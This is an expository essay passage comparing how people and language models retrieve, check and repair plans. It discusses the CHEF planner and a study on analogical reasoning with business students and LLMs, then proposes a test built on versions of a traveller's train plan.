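Language models that retrieve plans don't necessarily plan just because people who retrieve them do. If CHEF lost its simulator and repair stage, it would still retrieve recipes by matching goals and replace green beans with broccoli. But it could no longer reason about a failure, because it would not detect that the broccoli was soggy or work out why. A comparison between people and language models therefore has to cover how they check and repair what they retrieve.

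*Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study in *Strategy Science*, compares people and models on part of this, extending the experiments with the fortress and the tumour. The researchers gave 199 business students and eight language models two stories to read. One was about destroying a tumour with several weak rays. The other, about dolphins, illustrates *survivorship bias*, the mistake of judging only by the cases that survive to be counted. Each participant then had to solve one of two business problems. One was a factory's supply problem, solved by splitting something up and bringing it together again, as with the rays. The other was a staff training problem that involved survivorship bias. The researchers told some participants that one of the stories might help, but not which one.

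After the hint, 70 to 75 percent of the stories that people used were the right ones (*precision*), but people used the right story in only 20 to 40 percent of the cases where it applied (*recall*). The models had nearly 100 percent recall but generally lower precision, which means that they rarely missed a useful analogy and tended to misapply analogies more often than people did.

For example, some models applied the tumour story to the training problem. They reasoned that because the doctor had split one strong ray into several weak ones, the company should replace its single training programme with a different one for each department. The suggestion makes sense, but it doesn't address the flaw in the company's evidence.

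This contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Without a hint, recall was close to zero for people and for nearly all the models, so the models were not much better than people at noticing an analogy by themselves. The hint may also have encouraged the models to use a story whether or not it fitted. Models that write out their reasoning before answering came close to people's precision after the hint, and they solved far more of the problems.

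The estimate of people's precision rests on very few cases. The 107 people who got no hint reported using a story only 20 times, and they chose the right one 16 of those times. With the tumour story, they were wrong in four of seven cases. People who seldom use an analogy have few chances to misapply one. The study also relied on self-reports of which stories were used, which may be inaccurate for both people and models.

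Still, the study shows why it isn't enough to say that people and models both retrieve. Many of the models that answer without first writing out their reasoning were worse than people, overall, at using the right story and rejecting the wrong one. The comparison with people is more convincing for models that do write out their reasoning. But choosing the right story is only the first step, and the study did not test whether a person or model that started with the wrong one would notice and correct the mistake.

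### The same test for people and models

A fair standard would be the same for a person and a language model. Neither should lose credit for starting from memory, or gain credit for a plan that somebody else corrected. If a fire commander only has to imagine his plan and look for problems, a model should not have to prove that its plan will work. A person who recites last year's plan should also have to show that he can cope with changed circumstances, if a model has to.

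One could test this by giving both of them a stored plan, a description of the available actions and several versions of a new problem. With the traveller's train plan, the versions might be:

- The station has a new name, but nothing else has changed. The plan still works.
- The trains are on strike. The plan fails, but the traveller can repair it.
- The flight is cancelled, and she now only has to meet a colleague at the station. She can still carry out the plan, but the ticket and the train no longer serve a purpose.

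A planner that always keeps the stored plan will do well on the first version and badly on the others. One that changes the plan whenever anything looks different may repair it after the strike but will spoil it when only the name is new. To do well on all three versions, a planner has to work out which changes matter to the goal. The first version also helps to separate difficulty with unfamiliar names from difficulty with planning.

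The examples would have to be less familiar than a train strike, since people and models may already have a stored plan for one. Researchers could invent new actions and rules, as they did with board games. They should also ask both people and models to explain what each step is for, and compare these explanations with what happens when they remove the step or its purpose.

The strongest language models would probably do well on such a test if it gave the preconditions and effects of every action, since Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro could plan using actions with meaningless names. Everyday plans are harder to judge, because nobody lists all the preconditions of getting to an airport. Both the traveller and the model have to recall that train workers can strike before they can check whether there is a strike today.
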